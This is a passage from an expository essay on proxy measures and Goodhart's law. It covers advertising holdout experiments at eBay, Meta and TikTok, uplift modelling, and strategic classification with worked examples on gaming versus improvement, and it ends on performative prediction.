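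The opposite mistake is more common because firms profit from it. *Manufacturing Preferences* (2026) describes how Edward Bernays, a nephew of Sigmund Freud, helped break the taboo against women smoking, opening the female market to tobacco companies. Bernays applied his uncle's ideas about unconscious desire to commerce. According to the essay, his insight was that instead of arguing with people about whether they want something, a seller can create the conditions under which they will want it. Over the following century, the companies made billions of dollars from the new market, and millions of women died of cancer.

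If a tobacco company's profile of its likely customers had included women, the overlap between the profile and its actual customers would have risen as women took up smoking. The number of buyers would have risen too, so adding it to the score would have made the campaign look even better. Counting only returning customers would not have helped, because nicotine is addictive and many of the new customers bought cigarettes for the rest of their lives.

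## What advertising experiments show about changing who buys

Critics of online advertising tell a story about a pizzeria that hires three teenagers to hand out coupons. Customers use far more of one teenager's coupons than the others' because he hands them out in the pizzeria's waiting area. This is a *selection effect*, an apparent result that arises because the people reached would have acted the same way anyway. Nearly everyone who takes a coupon from him buys a pizza, so his precision is close to 100%, but he has not changed who buys.

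A firm that advertises to its customer profile may be doing the same thing on a larger scale. To find out, it needs to know its *incremental sales*, the purchases that would not have happened without the advertisement:

$$\text{incremental sales} = \text{sales with the advert} - \text{sales to the same people without it}.$$

Nobody can observe the last term, because the same people cannot both see an advert and not see it. A randomised experiment estimates it with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not get the advert. As *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out, the comparison uses each group's total purchases, so it does not matter which shop or website records the sale. A test like this would show no extra sales from the coupons of the boy in the waiting area, because diners without coupons would buy just as many pizzas.

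### What eBay was paying for

For years eBay paid search engines to show its adverts, even to people who had typed "eBay" into the search box. Consultants believed that $20 million of this brand-name advertising brought in $245.6 million. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes a 2012 experiment in which eBay stopped buying these brand-name adverts on two search engines but kept them on Google. Clicks on eBay's free link in the ordinary search results replaced about 99.5% of the lost clicks.

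Adverts for other searches, such as the name of a guitar, were more likely to reach someone who was not already going to eBay. eBay switched these off for about eight weeks in a random 30% of American market areas, and sales there hardly changed. The company had been losing about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on search adverts. A conventional regression on eBay's data gave an estimated return of more than 1,600%, because spending on search adverts rises when and where people are already keen to buy.

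eBay's adverts influenced new and infrequent users. Frequent users accounted for most of the cost but bought the same amount with or without the adverts. So the adverts brought a few people into eBay's customer base, but eBay paid mainly to reach people who were already in it. A less famous firm might do better, because fewer people have heard of it and because a rival could buy the top advert on searches for its name. eBay had few rivals who could take its customers that way.

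### Can statistics replace the experiment?

Firms lose sales when they withhold adverts that work, so many would rather compare the people who saw an advert with similar people who did not. But a platform such as Facebook auctions each chance to show an advert, and the winner depends partly on a prediction of how the user will respond. The people who see an advert are therefore already more likely to buy.

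Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) presented 15 randomised experiments on Facebook, each with between 2 million and 150 million users. The study, published in 2019, reported that in half of the experiments, the standard statistical methods all misestimated the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of about three.

A later and larger study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), tried to recover the result of each of 663 experiments without using its control group. The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than most advertisers ever see. One method, matching, compared people with similar estimated chances of seeing the advert. The other, double machine learning, used flexible models to predict both who would see the advert and who would buy, and then looked for a link between the errors in the two predictions. The table gives the median *lift*, the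 percentage by which the adverts increased an action among the people who saw them.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models, because platforms do not keep the auction details that would explain why one user saw an advert and another did not. Their sample includes only advertisers who chose to run experiments, so other firms' lifts may differ.

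A lift of 5% means that of every 105 purchases by people who saw the adverts, 100 would have happened anyway. The imaginary hand-cream campaign had a much larger effect, raising the number of young buyers from 90 to 150. A 5% lift would have added four or five young buyers and raised overlap from 35% to 36%. Refitting the profile raised overlap to 55%. If a real firm reports that its profile matches its customers much better soon after an ordinary campaign, redrawing or a selection effect is a more likely explanation than steering.

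### How many customers the adverts really won

Many firms use attribution rules to decide which advert gets credit for a sale. A common rule credits the last advert a buyer clicked in the seven days before buying. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) compared this rule with 2,226 experimental results from Meta, Facebook's parent company, in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*. On average, the rule overstated the number of purchases that adverts caused per dollar spent by a factor of 1.33. The factor was 1.2 for e-commerce firms and 2.0 for travel firms, so about half of the travel purchases that the rule credited to adverts would have happened without them.

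The error can be much larger. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 rounds of experiments on the adverts TikTok buys to attract new users. In the eight comparisons published, attribution overstated the number of new users gained by between 179% and 334%, so between 64% and 77% of the users credited to the adverts would have joined anyway. This may be unsurprising for an app that most people have heard of, and it resembles what happened at eBay.

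These counts can still be useful once experiments have shown how to correct them. On Meta, the campaigns with the most last-click sales per dollar also tended to have the most incremental sales per dollar (a rank correlation of 0.89). A model trained on the experiments to relate the two measures explained 88% of the variation in incremental results per dollar in campaigns outside its training data, while the uncorrected count explained 19%. The model did less well on kinds of firm it had not been trained on. For travel firms, it explained 25 percentage points less of the variation when trained only on other firms than when trained on travel firms.

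TikTok uses a similar correction, and its estimates were within 10% of the experimental results in all eight comparisons. After the company began using these estimates to move its budget, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues, who work there, had no comparison group for this change, so something else may have contributed.

### Adverts do have some effect

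Advertising sometimes does more than find existing customers. *When Less Is More* describes an experiment on 3 million Yahoo! users in which a retailer's adverts increased sales by 3.6%. In *Does Retail Advertising Work?*, Lewis and Reiley describe an earlier experiment on more than a million people, in which one retailer's adverts also clearly increased sales. The increase occurred both online and in shops, and lasted for weeks after the campaign.

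However, both experiments used people who were already in the retailer's records. If existing customers buy more, the firm earns more, but T, the set of people who buy from it, stays the same. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence that adverts can enlarge T. It reports a large field experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which advertising increased the number of purchasers as well as revenue, though some advertisers got much better returns than others.

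Many firms could not detect such effects even with an experiment. Lewis and Rao (2015) examined 25 large ones, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a firm often could not tell a very good campaign from one that lost money. The trouble is that most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. The standard deviation of individual sales is commonly about ten times the average. With n people in each of two equal groups, the standard error of the difference, as a share of average sales, is then

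$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With 1.5 million people in each group, this is about 1.2%, which is small enough to detect an increase of 3.6%. With 50,000 in each group, it is about 6.3%, and the same increase would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Attribution reports give a precise number in either case, which may be one reason marketing departments like them.

### Why clicks are a poor proxy

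Purchases are rare as well as noisy. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues studied 58 campaigns from 2011. In about half of them, fewer than one advert in a million led to a purchase. Advertisers therefore look for a more common action to stand in for buying, usually a click on the advert.

For each campaign, the firm showed adverts to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for one to five months. Dalessandro and colleagues then trained three models on the results, one to predict clicks, one to predict visits to the brand's website, and one to predict purchases. They tested all three on predicting purchases. With the fullest set of data, the fifth of browsers that the click model ranked highest contained 0.91 times as many buyers as a random fifth would. The figure was 1.21 for the purchase model and 1.61 for the site-visit model.

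Models trained on site visits predicted purchases better than models trained on purchases, because there were far more visits to learn from and the visitors were similar enough to the buyers. In the few campaigns with plenty of purchases, this advantage seemed to disappear.

Clicks were also plentiful, but the people who clicked did not resemble the people who bought. Dalessandro and colleagues suspect that the industry caused this by judging adverts on their clicks for years. It had learned to make flashing adverts that promised prizes, and people clicked on them with no interest in the product. If they are right, this is an example of Goodhart's law, and clicks may have been a better proxy before the industry optimised for them.

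Site visits can still mislead a firm about how many extra sales its advertising causes, because people who were going to buy anyway are very likely to visit the website.

### Different adverts reach different people

Firms also use experiments to choose between adverts. In a typical A/B test on a platform, the platform randomly makes each user eligible to see either advert A or advert B. Its algorithm then chooses which eligible users see each advert, favouring those most likely to respond to it, so the two adverts reach different mixes of people. This pattern is called *divergent delivery*.

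Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, imagine a landscaper who wants to know whether to promote gardens as beautiful or as good for the environment. Suppose the beauty advert gets a response from 3% of craft enthusiasts and 10% of nature lovers, while the environmental advert gets 2% and 8%. Beauty is the better message for both groups. But if 80% of the beauty advert's viewers are craft enthusiasts and 80% of the environmental advert's are nature lovers, the landscaper will see a response rate of 4.4% for beauty and 6.8% for the environment. The environmental message will look better, so the landscaper may use it on every van and leaflet.

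Braun and Schwartz came across the problem while testing recruitment adverts for the City of Detroit. The adverts reached 96,150 people, of whom 50.2% were women. Women made up 52.2% of the people reached by an advert for a job in the domestic violence unit, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those reached by an advert for a patrol officer, which had a man in the foreground. These differences are small, but gender is one of the few characteristics that the platform reports. Advertisers cannot check or correct for the many others that the algorithm uses.

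Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured some of those others in a much larger study, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They compared the audiences within 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers Meta's system uses to summarise each user. The audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, in 22% of the comparisons. In 3,204 tests that compared an advert with a holdout, the audiences differed by that much in only 0.16% of the comparisons.

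Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and they defend divergent delivery as deliberate, because an advertiser who will keep using the platform wants to know how an advert performs with the audience the algorithm will find for it. That is reasonable, but these A/B tests have no holdout and count only the sales attributed to each advert, so the winner may just be the advert the algorithm showed to more people who were about to buy. Burtch and colleagues also found that the imbalance disappeared when the advertiser gave both adverts the same restrictive settings. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions, although 17 more from a longer period gave the same result.

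### Does the change last?

Even without advertising, a firm can sometimes change who buys by asking people about their plans. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) studied surveys that asked more than 40,000 American households what they planned to buy. Asking people once whether they intended to buy a car made them roughly a third more likely to buy one. Psychologists call this the *mere-measurement effect*. Asking repeatedly, however, made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy.

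Suppose a firm's proxy category is the people who say they will buy. If being asked makes keen people keener and reluctant people more reluctant, their answers will match their purchases more closely than their intentions would have if nobody had asked. Across three field studies, Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) estimated that the correlation between intentions and purchases was on average 58% higher among people who took a survey than among similar people who did not. In an earlier study of an online grocer, the same researchers found that asking customers about future orders brought them back sooner, but that this effect faded quickly after about three months.

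Marketing researchers at the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute in Australia, and others who follow the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg, argue that rival brands sell to much the same kinds of people. If 30% of the people who buy one toothpaste are under 35, the figure for its competitors will usually be close to 30% too. Uncles and colleagues (2012) reported that this pattern held across 50 product categories and 25 years of data. This is evidence against lasting change. If advertising to a chosen profile had a strong and lasting effect on who buys a brand, decades of it should have made the buyers of rival brands differ more.

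This is a serious problem for a firm that thinks it has created its own type of customer, because its customer profile probably describes people who buy that kind of product from anyone. But the data would also look like this if rivals advertised to the same people and their efforts cancelled out. The data also compare brands within a category, so they cannot rule out a change in the whole category. When women took up smoking, the customers of every cigarette brand could change while the brands' profiles stayed similar to one another.

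Another objection is that age, sex and income may be the wrong things to compare. Yang, Allenby and Fennell (2002) found that a person's preference between brands varies with the situation and with what the person wants from the product. Two brands could therefore have customers of the same age who buy for different reasons. This possibility weakens the claim that brands have no distinctive customers, but it does little to help a firm whose profile is "people between 18 and 35".

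### Advertising to the people it will change

If the aim is to win customers, the firm should choose people by how much the advert will change what they do. This is the idea behind *uplift modelling*. For a person with characteristics x, the uplift is

$$u(x) = \Pr(\text{buys} \mid x, \text{advert}) - \Pr(\text{buys} \mid x, \text{no advert}).$$

Suppose a firm can afford to advertise to 100 people and must choose one of four groups of that size.

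| Group | Buyers without the advert | Buyers with the advert | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Waverers | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Uninterested | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Easily annoyed | 60 | 40 | −20 |

A model that predicts purchases will select the regulars, and 90 of them will buy after seeing the advert, but the firm will gain no customers. An uplift model will select the waverers, and the firm will gain 20 customers. Yet the overlap between the people shown the advert and the firm's buyers is 53% with the regulars (90 out of 171) and only 12% with the waverers (30 out of 251). A manager who earns a bonus for overlap would therefore choose the regulars.

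In two field experiments on customer retention, Ascarza (2018) found that the customers most at risk of leaving were not necessarily the best ones to contact. Some would leave whatever the firm did, and a message could prompt others to leave.

A firm needs data from a randomised experiment to train an uplift model. The simplest method fits one model to the people who could see the advert and another to the holdout, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Dalessandro and colleagues argue that site visits should also help here, because they ought to predict purchases both with and without an advert, whereas clicks cannot because people who have not seen an advert cannot click on it.

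But two good predictions can give a bad estimate of the difference between them. If someone has a 1% chance of buying and the advert raises it by a twentieth, the uplift is 0.05 percentage points. An error of a tenth in either prediction is about 0.1 percentage points, twice the uplift. Other methods therefore model the difference directly, for example with a decision tree that divides people where the advert's effect varies most. With either approach, the firm can check the model by running a new experiment, sorting people by predicted uplift, and seeing whether the gap in purchase rates between those who could see the advert and the holdout is widest among those with the highest predictions.

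All this takes a lot of data, and the experiments that Lewis and Rao examined were often too small to measure even an average effect. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* proposes routinely withholding ads from a random part of every audience, so that each campaign adds to the training data. The firm should also train the model only on purchases that people keep, or it will favour people who buy on impulse and then ask for a refund.

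## Causes and mere signs: when pushing on the proxy moves the target

Whether pushing on a proxy moves the target depends on why the two went together. Visits to a brand's website, for example, predict purchases well, but a firm that paid strangers to visit would get many more visits and few extra sales. People visit and buy because the product already interests them, and paying strangers to visit does not give them that interest.

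### Three reasons for the same correlation

Suppose 12 of the 30 children in a class read at home every day, and 10 of the 30 are good readers. The daily readers are the proxy category, P, and the good readers are the target category, T. Eight children are in both categories and 14 are in at least one, so the overlap is 8/14, or 57%.

These figures fit at least three causal diagrams. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. To see how the diagrams differ, suppose the school persuades the other 18 children to read at home every day too.

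| Diagram | Why P and T go together | Good readers afterwards | Overlap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → T | Reading at home makes children better readers | 20 | 67% |
| T → P | Good readers enjoy reading, so they do it at home | 10 | 33% |
| P ← U → T | Parents who love books (U) encourage both | 10 | 33% |

At the start, two-thirds of the children who read at home daily read well, compared with one in nine of the other children. Suppose every child then starts reading at home daily. If reading at home accounts for the whole difference, two-thirds of the class will end up reading well. If it accounts for none of the difference, nobody's reading improves, and overlap falls because P now includes everyone.

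The truth is probably a mixture, since children who read more get better at it and then want to read more. The school could run an experiment like eBay's to find out how much home reading helps, by persuading only a random half of the 18.

A mere sign can still be a good measure. If good readers read at home because they enjoy it, better teaching will lead to more home reading, and the school can use home reading to check on its teaching. Mateusz draws this arrangement as intervention → target → measure in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. Acting on the measure instead may leave the target unchanged. For example, researchers long suspected that the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease help to cause it, so they tried to develop drugs that target the plaques. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help the patient.

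Even a proxy that causes the target can mislead if other causes matter too. *Constructing Goodhart* uses a nail factory like Armstrong's, but judged by the number of nails instead of their weight. Buying more machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. But using a smaller mould also increases the number, and it makes the nails less useful. The proxy is safe only if it is a bottleneck, meaning that everything the factory can change affects the value of its nails only through the proxy.

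The post adds that most factories have already made the changes that improve one thing without harming another. If so, these factories can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker.

### Improvement and gaming

Often the people being classified change the proxy themselves, like the loan applicants who pay off a credit card to satisfy a lender. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a player called Jury designs a classifier, and a player called Contestant can then spend money or effort to change his features before Jury classifies him. Problems of this kind are now called *strategic classification*, and they are a special case of performative prediction, where a prediction changes what it predicts. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method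 can always find even a locally best rule for these problems.

In the original game, Jury wants to classify people by the features they started with, so any change to those features is unwelcome. Jury can defend against this by setting a higher threshold. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600, and every applicant is willing to do what it takes to gain up to 50 points. If the bank requires 650, everyone who started at 600 or above can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted.

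However, the people who started between 600 and 649 have to spend money or effort to show that they were good borrowers all along. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this the *social burden* of a rule f, defined as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be classified as qualified:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{f(x')=1} c(x,x') \,\middle|\, y=1\right].$$

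Here y = 1 means the person is qualified, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing features from x to x′. The paper finds a trade-off between this burden and the institution's accuracy.

Raising the bar by the full 50 points makes less sense if the extra points reflect a real change. Someone who gains them by paying off debts may now be a better borrower. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) compares the best bar in three situations where the bank uses a single score. The best bar is lowest if nobody changes, highest if people change only their scores, and in between if their chances of repaying change too.

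Their model assumes that someone who raises their score to 650 is as likely to repay as someone who already had that score. They consider this reasonable when the features are skills or real credentials. But this assumes that the features cause the outcome. If a high score is only a sign of a careful borrower, a careless borrower who reaches 650 is no more likely to repay than before.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal diagrams to separate *improvement* from gaming. A software company favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which anyone can help to write. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better programmers, they have improved. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the applicants have gamed the rule, even though they did exactly the same work.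 For a rule f and a true outcome Y, Miller and colleagues define the improvement it produces as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ before}].$$

They say a rule incentivises improvement if this average is positive and gaming otherwise. The average can be positive even when there is a lot of gaming, because a few applicants who learn a great deal can offset many who learn nothing.

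Changing a mere sign can also do harm. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) cites Virginia Eubanks's concern about a tool that predicts which children are at risk. If the tool counts a family's use of public services such as food stamps as a sign of risk, parents may go without help to look safer.

### Why a designer needs causal knowledge

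In their main theorem, Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement must already know, at least implicitly, which variables cause which. Their proof uses a hypothetical consultant who always finds such a rule if one exists, and otherwise says so.

Suppose a school knows that home reading and reading skill are directly causally linked, but not which causes the other. It asks the consultant for a rule that will raise reading skill when children can change only how much they read at home. If the consultant finds one, home reading affects skill; if not, skill affects home reading. By asking the same kind of question about every link, the school could work out the direction of every arrow in a much larger causal diagram. Observation alone usually cannot reveal these directions, so the consultant must have some other source of causal knowledge.

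The theorem assumes that people can always raise an effect, on average, by changing its cause. Good design is still possible under the theorem, because experiments can supply the missing knowledge. For example, a school runs a rough experiment when it tries several rules and keeps the one after which children read better.

A tempting shortcut is to reward only features that cause the outcome. But Miller and colleagues show that a rule can produce improvement without rewarding any of them. Suppose that practice improves a designer's skill, and skill improves their portfolio. An employer looks only at the portfolio, which designers can also polish without becoming more skilled. If a designer raises practice by a and the portfolio by b, the cost is

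$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11}a^2 + 2C_{12}ab + C_{22}b^2\right).$$

When C₁₂ is negative, practising and improving the portfolio together takes less effort than doing each separately, perhaps because a designer who practises has more good work to show. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.75, the designer does best to raise practice by 0.75 and the portfolio by 1.25. Skill rises by 0.75 although the employer never looked at practice. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0, the portfolio improves by 1 and skill does not change. So the employer needs to know what designers find easy to do as well as what makes them skilled.

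### Getting students to study

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each score, and ask which rules lead people to spend their effort well. In their main example, a student has a fixed amount of time and a teacher combines test and homework marks into a grade. The student can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet.

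Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and their homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. If only the test counts towards the grade, the student will cheat. If the two marks count equally, the student will study, because an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying raises the grade fastest whenever the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, because it is the only activity that raises both marks.

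Now suppose that cheating and copying add 5 points an hour. The student can get the benefit of an hour's study from 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and have 12 minutes left over. No rule that rewards higher marks can make studying the best choice. In general, the teacher can get the student to spend all their time studying only if

$$\frac{s_T}{g_T} + \frac{s_W}{g_W} \ge 1,$$

where s_T and s_W are the points that an hour of study adds to the test and homework marks, g_T is what an hour of cheating adds to the test mark, and g_W is what an hour of copying adds to the homework mark. The left-hand side is 1.33 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

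Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can produce a particular division of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too. A teacher who cannot find weights that work would therefore do better to make cheating harder or set a different kind of assignment than to try a more complicated formula.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) sums up the lesson by requiring that some way of improving be more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. This is right as long as efficiency is measured by the final grade, because cheating and copying are more efficient than studying on each individual mark, even when the student chooses to study.

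### A model with two kinds of effort

A smaller model shows how the weights in a score affect the outcome. A job seeker puts effort e₁ into learning a trade and e₂ into polishing applications. An employer scores applicants with weights w₁ and w₂, and the job seeker chooses both efforts to maximise

$$w_1e_1 + w_2e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_1e_1^2 + c_2e_2^2\right).$$

The job seeker increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the score, which happens when

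$$e_1 = \frac{w_1}{c_1}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{w_2}{c_2}.$$

Only learning raises true skill, one for one. Let c₁ be 1 and c₂ be 0.25, so that polishing is much cheaper.

| Weights (learning, polishing) | Learning | Polishing | Rise in score | Rise in skill | Cost to job seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
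| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the score rises by 1.25 but skill rises by only 0.5. If the employer rewards only learning, both rise by 1, at a lower cost to the job seeker. An employer who judged the rules by how much scores rose would reward only polishing, which does not improve skill.

The model also shows how steering can produce a perfect match. Suppose there are 100 identical job seekers. Let P be those whose score rises by at least 1, and T those whose skill rises by at least 1. With equal weights, all 100 are in P and none is in T, so the overlap is zero. When the employer rewards only learning, all 100 are in both, and the overlap is 100%.

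Real job seekers have different costs, so the score can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Ana finds learning easier than the others do and polishing harder, so both of her costs are 0.5. With equal weights, she puts an effort of 1 into each, and her score and skill both rise by 1. Ben, who has the costs used in the table, raises his score by 1.25. If they started out equal, the employer will hire Ben, although Ana learned twice as much.

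Some recent papers describe AI developers in similar terms. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) divides a firm's investment into genuine quality and optimisation for a particular benchmark, a standard test of AI models. It argues that firms also have an incentive to influence the benchmark's design, and that this incentive grows with how much depends on the score. In the two-effort model, that would mean lobbying the employer to change the weights. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) concludes from its own model that evaluators can affect which capabilities developers work on by weighting some more heavily than others.

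An evaluator could instead keep the test questions secret, but in simulations reported in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), private tests did not always narrow the gap between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction.

### What happens when gaming gets cheaper

Before AI could write a cover letter in seconds, employers on the website Freelancer.com valued letters tailored to the job, which took time to write, even though writing one does not make anybody a better programmer. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to value these letters, because the workers who wrote them were more likely to complete the job. Economists call this *signalling*, and it works when the sign is easier to produce for people who have the quality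 it is supposed to show. After AI writing tools became common, tailored letters no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool that the website gave to some of its paying members in April 2023. Using it made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. Over the next five months, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer was 52% lower than before. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. These scores were probably a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

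When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters reveal nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the tool arrived. Both findings can be true, because employers can hire as many people as before but choose less able ones.

In the two-effort model, making polishing easier corrupts the score but does not reduce learning, because polishing does not make studying harder. If c₂ falls from 0.25 to 0.05 under equal weights, the score rises by 5.25 instead of 1.25, and skill still rises by 0.5. But if a student has a fixed number of hours, easier cheating can end studying altogether.

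A designer can also measure how hard each sign is to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that did this in Kenya, where some lenders base credit limits on how people use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use and, in an experiment with 1,557 participants, paid people to change particular habits. People found it easier to change the number of texts than the number of calls, outgoing communication than incoming, and the average length of their calls than how much the length varied.

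The researchers used these costs to build rules that would still work when people tried to game them. They then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When people knew how the rules worked, standard rules performed 23% worse on average, while the new rules performed about 8% worse. The method protects the proxy from gaming but does not improve the target, because copying a rich person's calling habits does not raise anyone's income.

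### Objections to rewarding only causes

In the two-effort model, the employer does best by rewarding learning and ignoring polish. Real employers cannot see how much someone has learned without a long trial, and the signs they can see contain useful information. Björkegren and colleagues object that a designer who uses only features with a causal or theoretical link to the outcome in effect assumes that nobody can fake those features and that anyone can fake all the others without effort. Most features can be faked, but only with some effort.

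Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, work out what a designer gives up by ignoring mere signs. In their example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay. Income affects repayment, while education is only a sign of family background, which also affects it. If the bank ignores education, it loses some information about background, but this adds only a limited amount of error. If it uses education and applicants start changing theirs to get loans, the error has no upper limit. In simulations, the best rule gave the mere sign less and less weight as people became willing to do more to be accepted, and eventually none. So ignoring such signs makes sense when people will do a lot to change them, but may throw away useful information when they won't.

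Góis and colleagues also describe a case in which a rule based only on causes makes no mistakes. Suppose that everyone above some income repays, whatever their background, and that every applicant whose repayment is in doubt is willing and able to reach that income. If the bank requires that income, everyone it accepts will repay. Steering has then produced a perfect match, and the applicants really have become better borrowers. But this depends on their being able to raise their incomes that far, which would be hard for most people.

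Change is also harder for some people than for others. Suppose the employer in the two-effort model hires only people who have raised their skill by 1. This costs 0.5 for someone with c₁ = 1 and 2 for someone with c₁ = 4, who might have less free time or live further from a college. If the job is worth 1 to each of them, only the first will try to get it.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, study a firm whose applicants can either manipulate their scores or improve, where improving is harder but raises the score more on average. They find that a firm that anticipates this will set a stricter threshold, which leads some unqualified people to improve instead of manipulating. Fairness rules, such as equal acceptance rates for two groups, can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm does not anticipate how people will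 respond, but a firm that anticipates their responses can satisfy the same rules and keep the incentive. However, the model assumes that everyone can improve, so it leaves out those who can't, whom a stricter threshold hurts most.

A stricter rule can help some of the people it rejects, because they would otherwise have taken out a loan, failed to repay it and lost their homes. Góis and colleagues show that if the harm from being wrongly accepted is large enough, people can be better off on average when the bank anticipates their behaviour, even though it accepts fewer of them.

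Finally, a feature can cause the outcome and still be the wrong thing to push. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, point out that diet affects cholesterol and cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease. People can lower their cholesterol by eating better or by taking statins, and both reduce the risk, but a doctor may prefer the change in diet because statins can have side effects. A health insurer that gave discounts for low cholesterol would reward both equally.

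Keeping the rule secret might not help. Efthymiou and colleagues find that people who are unsure how a rule works put more effort into the features they expect to matter most and are most certain about. These may not be the features the designer wants them to change. If customers know that the insurer looks at cholesterol but are unsure whether it looks at diet, some may choose the pills.

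## Predictions that change what they predict

Loan applicants and students change their behaviour because they want something from the bank or the teacher. A prediction can also change the behaviour of people who aren't trying to satisfy anyone. If a navigation app predicts that a back road will be the fastest way home, drivers take that road and slow it down. If a bank charges a customer more interest because it predicts that they are likely to default, the higher payments make default more likely. Researchers call it *performativity* when a prediction or classification influences the thing it predicts or classifies. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is called a performative utterance because saying it performs the apology instead of describing one.

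The app's prediction is self-defeating and the bank's is self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can arrange follow-up care for them. Other models predict which patients are likely to die, and a doctor who sees such a prediction may withdraw life-saving treatment.

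A hospital's records can be misleading when a model's predictions change how patients are treated. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return, 30 of them would return without help, and follow-up care keeps 20 of those 30 at home. Only 10 return, so precision falls from 30% to 10% because the hospital used the model well. Suppose another model flags 100 patients as likely to die, of whom 60 would die even with full treatment. If doctors withhold full treatment from 20 of the others and those 20 die, precision rises from 60% to 80%.

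### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that it was impossible to forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. They showed that forecasters can, in principle, adjust a public forecast for its own effect so that it still comes true.

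Suppose the forecast is a share between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome when the forecast is ŷ. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast. If it is 1, the outcome cannot be higher. So if R has no jumps, there must be at least one forecast in between, or at one of the ends, for which

$$R(\hat{y}) = \hat{y}.$$

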